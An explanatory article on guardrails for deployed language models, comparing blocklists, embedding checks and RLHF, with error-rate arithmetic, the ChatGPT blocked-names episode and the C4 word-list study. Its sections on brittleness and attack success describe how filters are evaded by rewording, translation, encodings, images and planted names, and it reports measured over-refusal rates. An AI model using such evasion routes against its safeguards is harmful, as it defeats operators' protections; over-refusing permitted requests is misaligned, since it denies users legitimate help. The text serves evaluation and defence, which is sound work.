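# RLHF, blocklists and embedding checks as guardrails for deployed language models

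## What the three guardrails are and how to tell whether one works

Companies deploy large language models as chat assistants, coding tools and customer-service agents. A model that has learned from much of the public internet can write things its operator does not want, such as weapon recipes, abuse, another customer's account details, or advice the operator is not licensed to give. A guardrail is any mechanism, inside the model or around it, that stops a deployed model from acting on disallowed requests or giving disallowed answers.

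Operators can choose from three main kinds of guardrail. A blocklist matches text against a list of forbidden strings. An embedding check converts text into a vector of numbers and blocks or allows the text depending on where that vector lies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model itself towards answers that people prefer, which can include refusals.

### One request through a deployed system

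Suppose a bank runs a chat assistant on its website. The assistant is allowed to explain the bank's products and help with payments, but not to tell customers where to invest. A customer types, "Should I put my savings into gold?"

The system can check this question before the model receives it. A blocklist with the entry "investment advice" finds no match, because the customer used other words. An embedding check compares the question with stored examples of people asking for investment advice and blocks it if it is close enough to them. The customer then gets a fixed reply such as "I can't help with that", and the model never runs.

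If the question passes the input check, it goes to the model. RLHF takes effect here through the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it continues any text, rather than through a separate component. Training has changed those weights so that the model is more likely to answer a question like this one with a polite refusal than with a tip about gold.

The system can also run the same blocklist and embedding check on the model's answer before the customer reads it. This helps because a harmless question sometimes gets a disallowed answer. For example, a customer who asks how the gold price changed this year may also get an investment recommendation. Some systems wait for the complete answer, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one at the AI company Anthropic that checks the answer while the model is writing it. Its classifier scores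 the new text together with the question, because an answer in code words can look harmless on its own.

*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes this sequence of prompt filter, model and output filter as a common configuration. It adds that the filters have to work within tight limits on time and computing power, which explains much about the filters people use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, about preparing the company's model Astra for release, lists trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and a layer that looks for abuse offline, after the conversation. In *SoK*, a survey of defences against jailbreaks, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) sort guardrails by whether they act before, during or after the model's run. An activation probe, a small classifier that reads the deployed model's internal activations, can act during the run.

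### The three mechanisms

A blocklist is a hand-written list of strings or patterns, and the system blocks any text that matches one. A pattern is usually a regular expression, a compact notation for a set of strings, such as all sixteen-digit numbers. A blocklist needs no training and produces no score, only a match or no match. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market*, by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared three cloud platforms as they stood before March 2025 and found that all three let customers add their own lists. *Foundation Models as Guardrails*, by Nguyen, Kavumba and colleagues, calls keyword filters fast and interpretable but poor at handling context and paraphrase. That description is fair, though some rules don't need context.

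An embedding is a vector of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings tend to have vectors that are close together. To build an embedding check, someone collects examples of disallowed text and runs them through an encoder, a small model that only produces embeddings. The system embeds each new text, then either measures how similar its vector is to the stored ones or passes it to a small classifier trained on labelled examples. Either method produces a score, and the check blocks the text if the score reaches a chosen threshold. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar method in NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from Nvidia, which embeds each prompt, finds the nearest stored examples and uses them to steer the conversation. A guard model, a separate language model trained or instructed to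 label requests or answers as allowed or disallowed, can do the same job but takes more computation.

In RLHF, annotators compare several answers to the same prompt and pick the best one. Developers use those choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers by how much people would like them, and then adjust the main model so that its answers score higher. If annotators prefer a refusal to a recipe for explosives, the model learns to refuse similar requests. Developers can't inspect or edit the resulting rule as they can a blocklist, or adjust it as they can an embedding check's threshold, because it is spread across the weights along with everything else the model has learned. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, stress that the assurance is statistical: the training data sample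 a tiny part of what users might type, and the annotators' choices reflect their own assumptions.

Not everyone calls RLHF a guardrail. Wang and colleagues reserve the word for external defences that leave the model's weights unchanged. Unit 42 and Nguyen and colleagues make the same distinction and use "alignment" for what training does, while *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) refers to internal and external safeguards. Ramnauth and colleagues, however, put training-time alignment first in their list of existing guardrail approaches. The distinction matters in practice because an operator who rents access to someone else's model can usually add filters but cannot retrain it as its maker can.

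Still, the wider sense is more useful for anyone deciding how to enforce a rule. Any of the three mechanisms might be used for the same job, and a filter can look more effective than it is when the model behind it refuses most of what the filter lets through. Wang and colleagues' definition of a successful jailbreak already reflects this, since the attack has to get past both the guardrail and the model's trained refusals.

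### Writing the requirement first

Dong and colleagues argue that guardrails are often hard to build because it is hard to establish what they are for. They point out that regulations differ between countries and that data privacy can matter less inside a company than in public. A requirement precise enough to test must specify what the rule covers, who will try to get around it, and which kind of mistake is worse.

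Some rules are about an exact string. For example, the bank may want to keep the code name of an unannounced product out of every answer, and a blocklist does that almost perfectly. Other rules are about a topic, like investment advice, which customers can raise in countless ways, so the check has to respond to meaning. Rules about intent are harder to enforce. "How does the bank check who is calling?" may come from a nervous customer or from a fraudster, and a check based only on that sentence can't tell them apart.

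The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) grades requests from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with two grey classes between. Beam complied with 87.7% of the clearly harmless requests but only 70.8% of the grey ones that were in fact harmless. It refused or pivoted away from 94.7% of the clearly harmful requests and 83.4% of the grey harmful ones. When the purpose was unclear, Beam was therefore more likely both to turn down harmless requests and to comply with harmful ones, and a stricter or looser setting would have reduced only one of these errors.

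Whether a guardrail works depends as much on who is using the model as on the guardrail's rule. A careless user is not trying to evade anything. A casual jailbreaker pastes in a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past the guardrails, that someone else has published. An adaptive attacker tailors the attack to the particular guardrail and keeps trying until something works. Unit 42 took its malicious prompts from a public benchmark and kept 123 that had already succeeded as jailbreaks, so its test is decent for casual jailbreakers but weak for more determined attackers. Evaluations often leave out these stronger attackers. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of a related kind of detector, which looks for signs that planted instructions have taken over a model working with tools, and found that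 only one tested against adaptive attackers.

Judging a guardrail also means weighing the harm each kind of mistake does. For the bank, one stray opinion about gold is a compliance problem, while a wrongly blocked customer is annoyed and has to phone. More false positives are acceptable when a missed case could do graver harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which deals with detecting users who may be suicidal, says the company has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of such conversations. The harm of a false positive also depends on what happens after the flag. If the text goes to a slower, better check, the user only waits a moment. Cunningham and colleagues could therefore let a lightweight first stage pass about 10% of traffic to one that used more compute. If the first stage had refused those requests outright, the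 product would have been unusable.

For the bank, a usable requirement might be that the check blocks at least 90% of requests for personal investment advice from customers who are not trying to evade it, and no more than one in a thousand other questions. The requirement is worth writing down because a test can show whether the check meets each part of it.

### Four grounds of comparison

A guardrail requires computing, adds delay and takes people's time. Wang and colleagues measure the delay as the average response time with the guardrail minus the response time without it, and they also record the extra memory it uses on the graphics processors. Cunningham and colleagues report that the predecessor to their system added 23% to the computing needed. People also have to write the blocklist, label examples for an embedding check or compare answers for RLHF.

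The smaller the change in wording that defeats a guardrail, the more brittle the guardrail is. A guardrail that fails after one misspelling is very brittle, while one that forces an attacker to rewrite the whole request and accept a less useful answer is less so. Brittleness has to be measured on reworded requests, because a guardrail can score high on the original examples and still fail on slight variations of them.

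Controllability is how quickly and precisely an operator can change a rule. If the bank obtains a licence to advise on pensions but nothing else, it needs a change that takes effect soon and leaves every other rule as it was. External filters are clearly faster to change, as Nguyen and colleagues note, because an operator can update or replace them without retraining the model. But the change can be imprecise, since a new threshold on an embedding check changes the verdict on every text near the threshold, whether or not the text is about pensions.

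A guardrail is interpretable if someone can trace its decisions to reasons. When a customer complains, the operator of a blocklist can look up the entry that matched. An embedding check provides a score and perhaps the nearest stored example. A model's refusal often comes with a fluent explanation, but the same model generated that explanation, and it may not describe what caused the refusal. Wang and colleagues caution that more interpretability might also open new ways to attack.

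### Measuring the errors

A guardrail can fail by letting through text it should block or by blocking text it should let through. Recall is the share of disallowed texts it blocks, and the false positive rate is the share of allowed texts it blocks. If a guardrail scores each text and blocks those at or above a threshold, lowering the threshold usually raises both measures and never lowers either.

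Unit 42 set every filter on its three platforms to the strictest level and sent them 1,000 harmless prompts and the 123 jailbreaks. Platform 1's input filter caught 53% of the jailbreaks and blocked 0.1% of the harmless prompts. Platform 2's caught 91% and blocked 0.6%, and Platform 3's caught 92% and blocked 13.1%. Platform 3 stopped two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 but wrongly blocked 125 more harmless prompts, a difference that recall alone doesn't show. Most of the harmless prompts Platform 3 blocked were questions about mathematics.

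RLHF is subject to the same two errors. When the model itself refuses a request it should have answered, the error is called over-refusal. In *Beam Model Technical Report*, the model refused or pivoted away from 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones, across all classes of request. It did not comply with the other 18.5% of harmless requests, but the test set was full of sensitive subjects and adversarial conversations. An ordinary user asking for a recipe would be refused far less often.

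Recall and false positive rate describe a classifier at one threshold. To compare two classifiers across all thresholds, researchers plot recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies and take the area under the curve, called AUC or AUROC. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen disallowed text scores higher than a randomly chosen allowed one, so 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 means one no better than chance. AUC is a reasonable way to choose between encoders, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to deploy a guardrail, because an operator runs at only one threshold. The false positive rate there is normally 1% or less, and that part of the plot can contribute at most a hundredth of the area.

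### Why most blocks can be wrong

Precision is the share of blocked texts that really were disallowed. Unlike the other measures, it depends on how common disallowed texts are.

If 1,000 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, a guardrail with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% catches 950 of them. It also blocks 1% of the 999,000 harmless requests, which is 9,990. About 8.7% of its 10,940 blocks are therefore correct, and it blocks more than ten harmless requests for each harmful one.

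The general formula, which Abbasi and colleagues use for their detectors, needs only three numbers. Write R for recall, F for the false positive rate and π for the prevalence, the share of all requests that are harmful:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

With recall fixed at 95%, the precision moves like this:

| Harmful requests per million | False positive rate | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Precision |
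|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 1% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49.0% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| 100 | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

In the top row, half of the test set is harmful, and the same guardrail appears to be almost never wrong. Real test sets are often closer to that row than to the others. In the evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. One of their own detectors had a seemingly respectable AUC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The AUC doesn't show this because it doesn't change with the attack rate.

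Real prevalence can be very low. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These people are in distress rather than breaking rules, but the same calculation applies. At a prevalence of 0.05%, about 4.5% of the flags from a check with the error rates above would be correct.

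Raising recall hardly improves precision. Even if the guardrail caught all 1,000 harmful requests in the example, precision would only reach 9.1%, whereas cutting the false positive rate to a tenth raises it to 48.7%. Some builders therefore choose a false positive rate first. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats, then measured how hard the system was to break. Their final version flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. It covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and such a low rate suits only harms that are even rarer. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a filter that flagged 0.05% of requests could catch at most half of the harmful ones.

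If one request in a thousand were harmful, the rates Unit 42 measured would make about 35% of Platform 1's blocks correct, 13% of Platform 2's and under 1% of Platform 3's. Platform 1's blocks would be the most trustworthy, even though it missed nearly half the jailbreaks. But its figure rests on a single harmless prompt that it blocked, which is thin evidence. To be 95% confident that a false positive rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 harmless requests without one wrong block.

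The harmless requests must also resemble the ones that real users send. Abbasi and colleagues could move their detector's precision from 0.039 to 0.117 by changing only how many of the harmless cases were difficult. Hardly anybody knows the exact prevalence of harmful requests. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which does similar calculations for impersonation fraud, recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of prevalences, and that seems right for chat systems too.

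A precision of 8.7% can still be acceptable. In the example, the operator wrongly blocks 9,990 harmless requests to stop 950 harmful ones, which is worthwhile if missing a harmful request does more than about ten and a half times as much harm as refusing a harmless one. Missing a request for help with a nerve agent clearly does, but the bank would have to decide whether missing a request for an opinion about gold does too.

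### Attack success rate, and whose refusal it was

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain a disallowed answer. It means little without a stated number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

It also measures the whole system, so a low figure may be due to the filter, the model's trained refusals, or both. Wang and colleagues therefore also report the share of attacks that the guardrail alone lets through. In Unit 42's tests, the output filters caught two harmful responses on one platform, one on another and none on the third. These counts don't show whether the filters were poor, because the models had often already refused, which left no harmful response to catch.

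Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, found an easy way to separate a filter's blocks from the model's own refusals. When a filter blocks a request, it returns a fixed refusal and the model never answers, so one can count the filter's blocks by searching for that exact string, then count the model's refusals among the remaining answers. They tested one text-only guard model in front of two different models, with 100 harmful prompts per condition. When the harmful request arrived as an image, the guard blocked none, and every refusal came from the model behind it. When the request arrived as disguised text, the guard produced 41% to 45% of the refusals. Its share rose to 99% when they gave it the plain request behind the disguise, which no deployed filter would have.

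To measure how much harm a guardrail prevents, a tester has to run the same attacks with it on and off and compare the share refused, since the model might have refused the same requests anyway. Zhang and colleagues ran this test on a model that readily answered harmful requests sent as images. The attacks succeeded 60% of the time with no filter, 59% and 61% with two text-only filters, and 2% with a filter that could process images.

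## Building a blocklist and where it breaks

Even for a rule as simple as the bank's ban on its product's code name, most of the work is deciding which variants of the name count as a match. Problems arise mainly when an operator uses a blocklist to enforce a rule about meaning.

### Choosing, normalising and matching

A good entry appears in disallowed texts and almost never in allowed ones. To check a candidate against allowed texts, the builder can run it over a large sample of ordinary conversations and count the hits. If no two entries hit the same message, the list's false positive rate is the sum of the entries' rates, so 500 entries that each hit one harmless message in 100,000 would block 0.5% of harmless messages, five times what the bank's requirement allows. Overlap between entries makes the real figure lower, but a list that only grows will block more harmless text every year.

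The next step is normalisation, which rewrites both the entries and the text into one standard form. A computer stores each character as a number, and "K" and "k" have different numbers. An ordinary letter and the wide version used in East Asian typesetting also have different numbers, and an accented letter can be stored as one character or two. A common sequence is to apply Unicode's compatibility normalisation (NFKC), which merges most variants of this kind, then ignore case, delete invisible characters and reduce every run of spaces to one. NFKC doesn't merge letters from different alphabets that look alike, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a", but the Unicode Consortium publishes a separate table of those.

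The simplest way to match a blocklist entry is to look for it anywhere in the text, so "buy gold" also matches "buy golden syrup". Whole-word matching avoids this by requiring a space, a punctuation mark, or the start or end of the text on each side of the entry. This method needs extra software for Chinese or Japanese, which don't put spaces between words, and it misses "buying gold" unless the builder lists that form too.

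Regular expressions cover many forms at once and suit identifiers best. A pattern for payment cards might accept sixteen digits with optional spaces. The builder can reduce false matches with the Luhn formula, a checksum that card numbers satisfy and about nine in ten random sixteen-digit numbers fail. Some patterns take extremely long to evaluate on certain inputs, so it's worth using a matching engine that guarantees a running time proportional to the length of the text.

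### Three entries against six answers

Suppose the bank's list has three entries: "project kestrel" (the code name), "buy gold", and any sixteen digits, with or without spaces. The system normalises each of the assistant's answers and looks for whole-word matches. The details of the new product are secret too.

| Answer | Should the list block it? | Match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "PROJECT  Kestrel opens to customers in May." | Yes | "project kestrel" | Correct block |
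| "You should buy gold before the price rises." | Yes | "buy gold" | Correct block |
| "Bullion would be a sensible home for your savings." | Yes | None | Miss |
| "A new savings account paying 5% opens in May." | Yes | None | Miss |
| "I can't tell you whether to buy gold." | No | "buy gold" | False block |
| "Your transfer reference is 4000 1234 5678 9010." | No | Sixteen digits | False block |

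Without normalisation, the capitals and double space in the first row would have prevented a match. Adding the Luhn formula would correct the result in the last row, because that reference number fails the check.

The other errors are harder to fix. Adding "bullion" would catch the third answer, but it would also block "Bullion means gold in bars". Deleting "buy gold" would let through the polite refusal in the fifth row, but also the tip in the second. Both contain that phrase and differ in what they recommend, which a list of strings can't represent. The fourth row is a different kind of miss, because the answer leaves out the code name but reveals everything the name was supposed to hide.

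### Why rewording defeats string matching

A rule against investment advice covers an unlimited number of phrasings, but the builder of a blocklist can list only the likely ones. That may be enough for careless users, who mostly use the likely phrasings, but it won't stop someone who reads the refusal and rewords the request.

Translation makes this worse because the translated text may share no characters with the original. A builder can translate the entries into the languages that customers use, but this makes the list longer and creates new accidental matches, since a forbidden word in one language may be an ordinary word in another.

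An encoding is any reversible rule for rewriting text. If the model can reverse the rule and the filter doesn't, the filter finds no match in the encoded text, but the model still recovers the request. Builders can decode standard encodings before matching, which also helps embedding checks. But there's no complete list of reversible rules, and a user can explain a new one to a capable model during a conversation.

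Normalisation only undoes variation that someone has anticipated and that can be reversed mechanically, such as case, spacing, invisible characters and lookalike letters. Taking it further causes errors. Deleting every space catches words that a user has spaced out letter by letter, but it also removes the word boundaries that stop an entry for "buy gold" from matching "buy golden syrup". Replacing digits with the letters they resemble would garble the card numbers that another entry is meant to catch.

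### Input, output and streamed text

Whether to scan questions or answers depends on the rule. The assistant must not reveal the code name, so the system scans answers. Scanning questions for it as well would block a journalist who has heard the name and asks about it, when the reply "I have no information about that" would do. Card numbers are a reason to scan questions, since customers paste them in and the bank may not want them in its logs. It is usually better to replace the digits with a placeholder and let the conversation continue than to block the message.

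Output scanning also catches some disguised requests, because the model may decode the request and write the forbidden string in plain text. It fails if the model also disguises its answer.

Most chat products stream the answer, showing each piece as the model produces it. A filter that checks each piece separately misses any blocklisted phrase split across pieces. Checking the accumulated text catches the phrase, but if the product displays each piece immediately, the reader sees most of the phrase before the filter matches it.

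The remedy is to hold back a little text. If the longest entry has L characters, the system keeps the latest L characters in a hidden buffer and releases the oldest one only after checking the text so far. When an entry is complete, all of it is still in the buffer, and the next character shows whether the word has ended. "Project Kestrel" has 15 characters, so the delay is a few words at most. The system has to count normalised characters, because otherwise someone could stretch a phrase past the buffer with extra spaces. No buffer is long enough for a pattern that allows any amount of text between two words, so the builder must limit that gap.

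After a match, the system can mask the string, replace the whole answer with a fixed message, or end the conversation. An unexplained error leaves honest users guessing why they were blocked. Naming the matched entry would tell them, but it would also let anyone extract the list. Even with a neutral message, people can check whether a string is on the list by trying it and seeing if it gets blocked. A sensible compromise is to tell users the general reason and how to complain, and to record the exact entry in a log that staff can read.

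### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT would not write the name David Mayer. The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) describes the program stopping partway through its answer, deleting the text already on the screen and displaying "I'm unable to produce a response." Users soon found five more such names. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that typing Mayer's name or either of two others anywhere in a prompt ended the chat, even in the middle of a conversation.

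| Name | Who it probably meant | Suspected reason |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 |
| Jonathan Turley | American law professor | Complained publicly in 2023 about an invented accusation |
| Guido Scorza | Italian data-protection lawyer | Wrote about using EU law to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted |
| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard law professor | None known |
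| David Faber | American television journalist | None known |
| David Mayer | Unclear, perhaps a theatre historian | A tool flagged the name by mistake, according to OpenAI |

OpenAI confirmed little of this. It said one of its tools had mistakenly flagged Mayer's name and kept it out of responses, and that the company had fixed the fault. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) adds that the tool had flagged the name for privacy protection. On the other names, a spokesman said only that ChatGPT might sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy, and that the company did not comment on individual cases.

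Reporters inferred the rest, with varying success. The evidence is best for Hood. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT had claimed he was among those found guilty in a bribery case, while his lawyers said he had reported the bribes. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), the dispute ended in April 2023 when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, and the site's reporters ran into the block on his name in the middle of that year. According to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, a reader noticed it about a month after Hood's threat. Both dates fit well with the April agreement.

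Ars Technica concluded that the other names were probably on the list because of similar complaints. Techdirt, which also thinks legal threats explain the list, objected that nobody outside OpenAI knew this. The Ars Technica reporter replied in the comments that OpenAI reads his work and had not disputed it. That is weak support, because OpenAI was declining to discuss individual cases.

Lawsuits don't explain which names OpenAI blocked. Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, writes that he never sued and that the company never contacted him. Zittrain said he had not asked to be excluded. ChatGPT would still write the name of Mark Walters, a radio host who had filed a defamation suit against OpenAI. Complaints and deletion requests are a plausible explanation for the blocks on Turley and Scorza, but explanations for Zittrain and Faber are little more than guesses.

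Ars Technica found that the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, through which developers send requests to the models, or in its test site for developers. So the filter was part of the ChatGPT product and not something the model had learned. Any company building on the API could therefore still receive the same false claims about Hood.

404 Media found that the error appeared even when users referred to Mayer without spelling out his name. A string filter could still produce this error, because the model could work out the name and write it in its answer, where an output scan would match it. Sewell (2024), in *Solved*, a blog post for the software company Builder.io, reports that a name with a middle initial got through. He attributes this to a strict regular expression, which is a reasonable guess for someone who can't see the filter.

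ChatGPT could not explain the blocks, because it had no access to the filter's rules or logs and could only produce plausible text about them. When The New York Times asked about the Mayer block after the fix, ChatGPT answered that it wasn't sure what had happened. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* quotes it suggesting privacy concerns, data biases and incomplete datasets. Without a proper explanation, people made up their own, and 404 Media counted five threads about Mayer on a conspiracy forum.

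The filter harmed bystanders because many people are called David Mayer. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil of that name. A string filter can't distinguish people who share a name. Reuben Binns, a computing professor at Oxford, told The Wall Street Journal that data protection needs some way to do so.

A narrower entry would not have solved Hood's problem either. Blocking his name only when it appears near "bribery" would spare his namesakes, but it would still suppress the true story that he exposed the bribery. Turley complained that OpenAI had removed the person instead of the error, and removing the person is more or less the only option with a blocklist.

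If a listed name ends the conversation, anyone who can put that name in the model's input can end it. The prompt engineer Riley Goodside showed this with an image that contained Mayer's name in barely legible lettering. ChatGPT stopped, and a user who had not noticed the lettering would not have known why. Ars Technica pointed out that a website owner could add a listed name to a page to keep ChatGPT from processing it. An assistant that reads incoming email or documents would have the same weakness. Outsiders gain less from triggering a match if the response is less drastic, such as masking the name, which would have removed two words instead of ending the session.

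By Monday 2 December, Techdirt found that Mayer's name worked again, and other outlets confirmed that the remaining five did not. There is little later evidence. On 25 April 2025, MRC Free Speech America (2025), an advocacy group that accuses OpenAI of censorship, reported that asking who Jonathan Turley was still produced the old error message. The group took this as a sign of political bias, which is hard to reconcile with a list that included an Australian mayor and an Italian lawyer, but its test is simple enough to believe. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 855*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, still listed only three reports in 2026, all from 2024. So at least one of the names remained blocked for almost five months after the publicity, and it is unclear whether any still are.

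### What a word list removed from C4

Six names are too few to estimate a rate of over-blocking. The best-known measurement of over-blocking by a word list comes from training data. Google assembled C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from web pages to train language models, and removed every page that contained any word from a public list of obscene and otherwise "bad" words. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the English part of the corpus without that step and examined what the list had removed.

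The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientations were especially likely to be removed. When the researchers read samples of 50 removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

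The list also removed pages in some dialects of English more often than others. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model to guess each page's dialect and found that the filter removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The dialect labels are rough, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

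Page length also seems to have affected which pages the list removed. The version without the word list has about 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the filtered version has 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens. The list removed under 8% of the pages but about 21% of the text, and a removed page was on average more than three times as long as one that stayed. This is consistent with removing a whole page for a single match, because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word.

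This was data filtering, so no user got a refusal, and the percentages don't apply to a chat product, which would have different texts and a different list. But the same mechanism means that an operator who blocks a whole answer for one listed word will block long answers more often than short ones, and will block some groups of users more than others if the list contains words those groups use innocently. A tester should therefore measure the false positive rate separately for each language, dialect and range of answer lengths, since an acceptable average can hide a very high rate for some customers.

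### Where lists are the right tool

Blocklists work best when the goal is to stop an exact string. Passwords and access keys are the clearest case. A key of 32 random hexadecimal digits is one of about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities, so ordinary text will almost never match it by accident, and a paraphrase of it is useless to a thief. But the list then contains live secrets and needs as much protection as they do. An encoded copy of the key could also get past the list and still be worth stealing, so against determined attackers it's much safer to keep the key out of the model's reach.

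Blocklists work well for account numbers, card numbers and customer identifiers, because patterns can describe their fixed formats. They also work well for web addresses that carry known illegal material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, compiles a list of addresses with child sexual abuse material for companies to block. If a court forbids an operator to print a particular name, a list entry carries out the order quickly and lets the operator show that it has complied. The entry also affects other people with the same name, so the operator should mask the name in answers but still let users type it.

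Lists are also useful as a stopgap. Sewell writes that Builder.io adds a pattern to a list of regular expressions when it needs to stop clearly malicious content at once, even though the company also has machine-learning filters. He defends OpenAI's name filter on the same grounds, arguing that retraining a model for a few names would be absurd. That is a fair defence of blocking a name for the first week, but a less convincing one for keeping it blocked for two years with no review and no way for the person named to appeal.

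Commercial platforms offer blocklists as one filter among several. Amazon's Bedrock, a service for running models, accepted up to 10,000 custom words or phrases of at most three words each, according to its 2025 documentation. Three words are enough for product names and slurs but too few for most phrases that would identify a topic. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety allowed 10,000 terms across all of a customer's lists. Nguyen and colleagues note that Bedrock can redact offending content as well as block it, and that Databricks, a data-platform company, lets customers attach their own regular-expression functions.

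China's regulation of generative AI includes keyword lists. TC260-003, a February 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, sets out basic security requirements for public generative-AI services. Under it, a provider's keyword library should generally have at least 10,000 entries and cover 17 listed risks. Each of the eight risks concerning "core socialist values" should have at least 200 entries, and each of the nine concerning discrimination at least 100. Those minimums total 2,500, so the provider decides how to allocate the other 7,500. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

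A library of that size is hard to run without blocking harmless requests. If its 10,000 entries never overlapped, each could match only one harmless request in ten million on average to stay within the bank's limit of one wrong block in a thousand. TC260-003 provides some protection against over-blocking by also requiring a test set of at least 500 questions that the service should answer, including questions about China's political system and history. The service may refuse no more than 5% of them, a limit fifty times the bank's.

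## Building an embedding check and where it breaks

The bank's blocklist missed the answer "Bullion would be a sensible home for your savings" because the answer contained none of the list's entries. An embedding check could catch it, since a good encoder gives that sentence a vector close to those of other investment tips. But the check measures only closeness, so it can flag a harmless text that lies close to the disallowed examples and miss a disallowed text that lies far from them.

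### From a text to a score

An encoder splits a text into tokens, computes a vector for each one and combines them into one vector for the whole text, often by averaging. The system then scales that vector to length one by dividing every number in it by the vector's length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which for vectors of length one is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

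The simplest check averages the vectors of the disallowed examples, scales the result to length one, and blocks any text whose cosine with this mean reaches a threshold. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the mean is (0.8, 0.6) and the threshold is 0.85. A text at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, so the check blocks it. A text at (0.96, −0.28) scores 0.768 − 0.168 = 0.60 and passes.

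A mean can be unlike any of the examples used to compute it. Two examples at (1, 0) and (0.28, 0.96) would produce the mean above, but each scores only 0.80 against it, so the check would let both examples through. This can happen when the examples cover different topics, such as share tips and pension transfers. Using a separate mean for each topic usually fixes it.

Another method compares the text with every stored example and keeps the highest cosine. The text at (0.96, −0.28), which passed the mean check, has a cosine of 0.96 with the example at (1, 0), so this method would block it at the same threshold. This method works better when the examples are scattered, but it is more sensitive to mislabeled examples, since one harmless question stored among the disallowed ones will cause it to block everything that resembles that question.

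The third method, logistic regression, learns from allowed examples as well. It multiplies the embedding x by a vector of weights w, adds a constant b, and turns the result into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Training adjusts w and b until p is high for most disallowed examples and low for most allowed ones. With w = (4, 8) and b = −6, the text at (0.6, 0.8) gets w·x + b = 2.8 and p = 0.94, while the text at (0.96, −0.28) gets −4.4 and p = 0.01. The mean check is also a weighted sum, with the mean's coordinates as weights, so both methods produce a flat boundary. Logistic regression has the advantage of using the allowed examples to help place that boundary. If nearly all the bank's customers write about savings, training can give little or no weight to the part of the embedding that reflects savings, whereas a mean of the disallowed examples includes that part.

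The score p is the chance that a text is disallowed only if disallowed texts are as common in use as in training. Suppose half the training texts were disallowed, but only one in a thousand real requests is. A request with p = 0.94 then has about a 1.5% chance of being disallowed, even if allowed and disallowed texts each look just as they did in training.

With enough labelled data, small classifiers of this kind can work quite well. The blogger drjulija trained a small neural network on embeddings of about 26,000 Wikipedia comments that people had labelled toxic or safe. It caught 96% of the toxic comments in a test set, against 78% for Meta's language model Llama 3 8B. The comparison somewhat favours the network, because Llama ran in a compressed form and had only written instructions, with no training on the labelled comments. The network's precision was 86% on a test set that was half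 toxic, so it also flagged about 16% of the safe comments.

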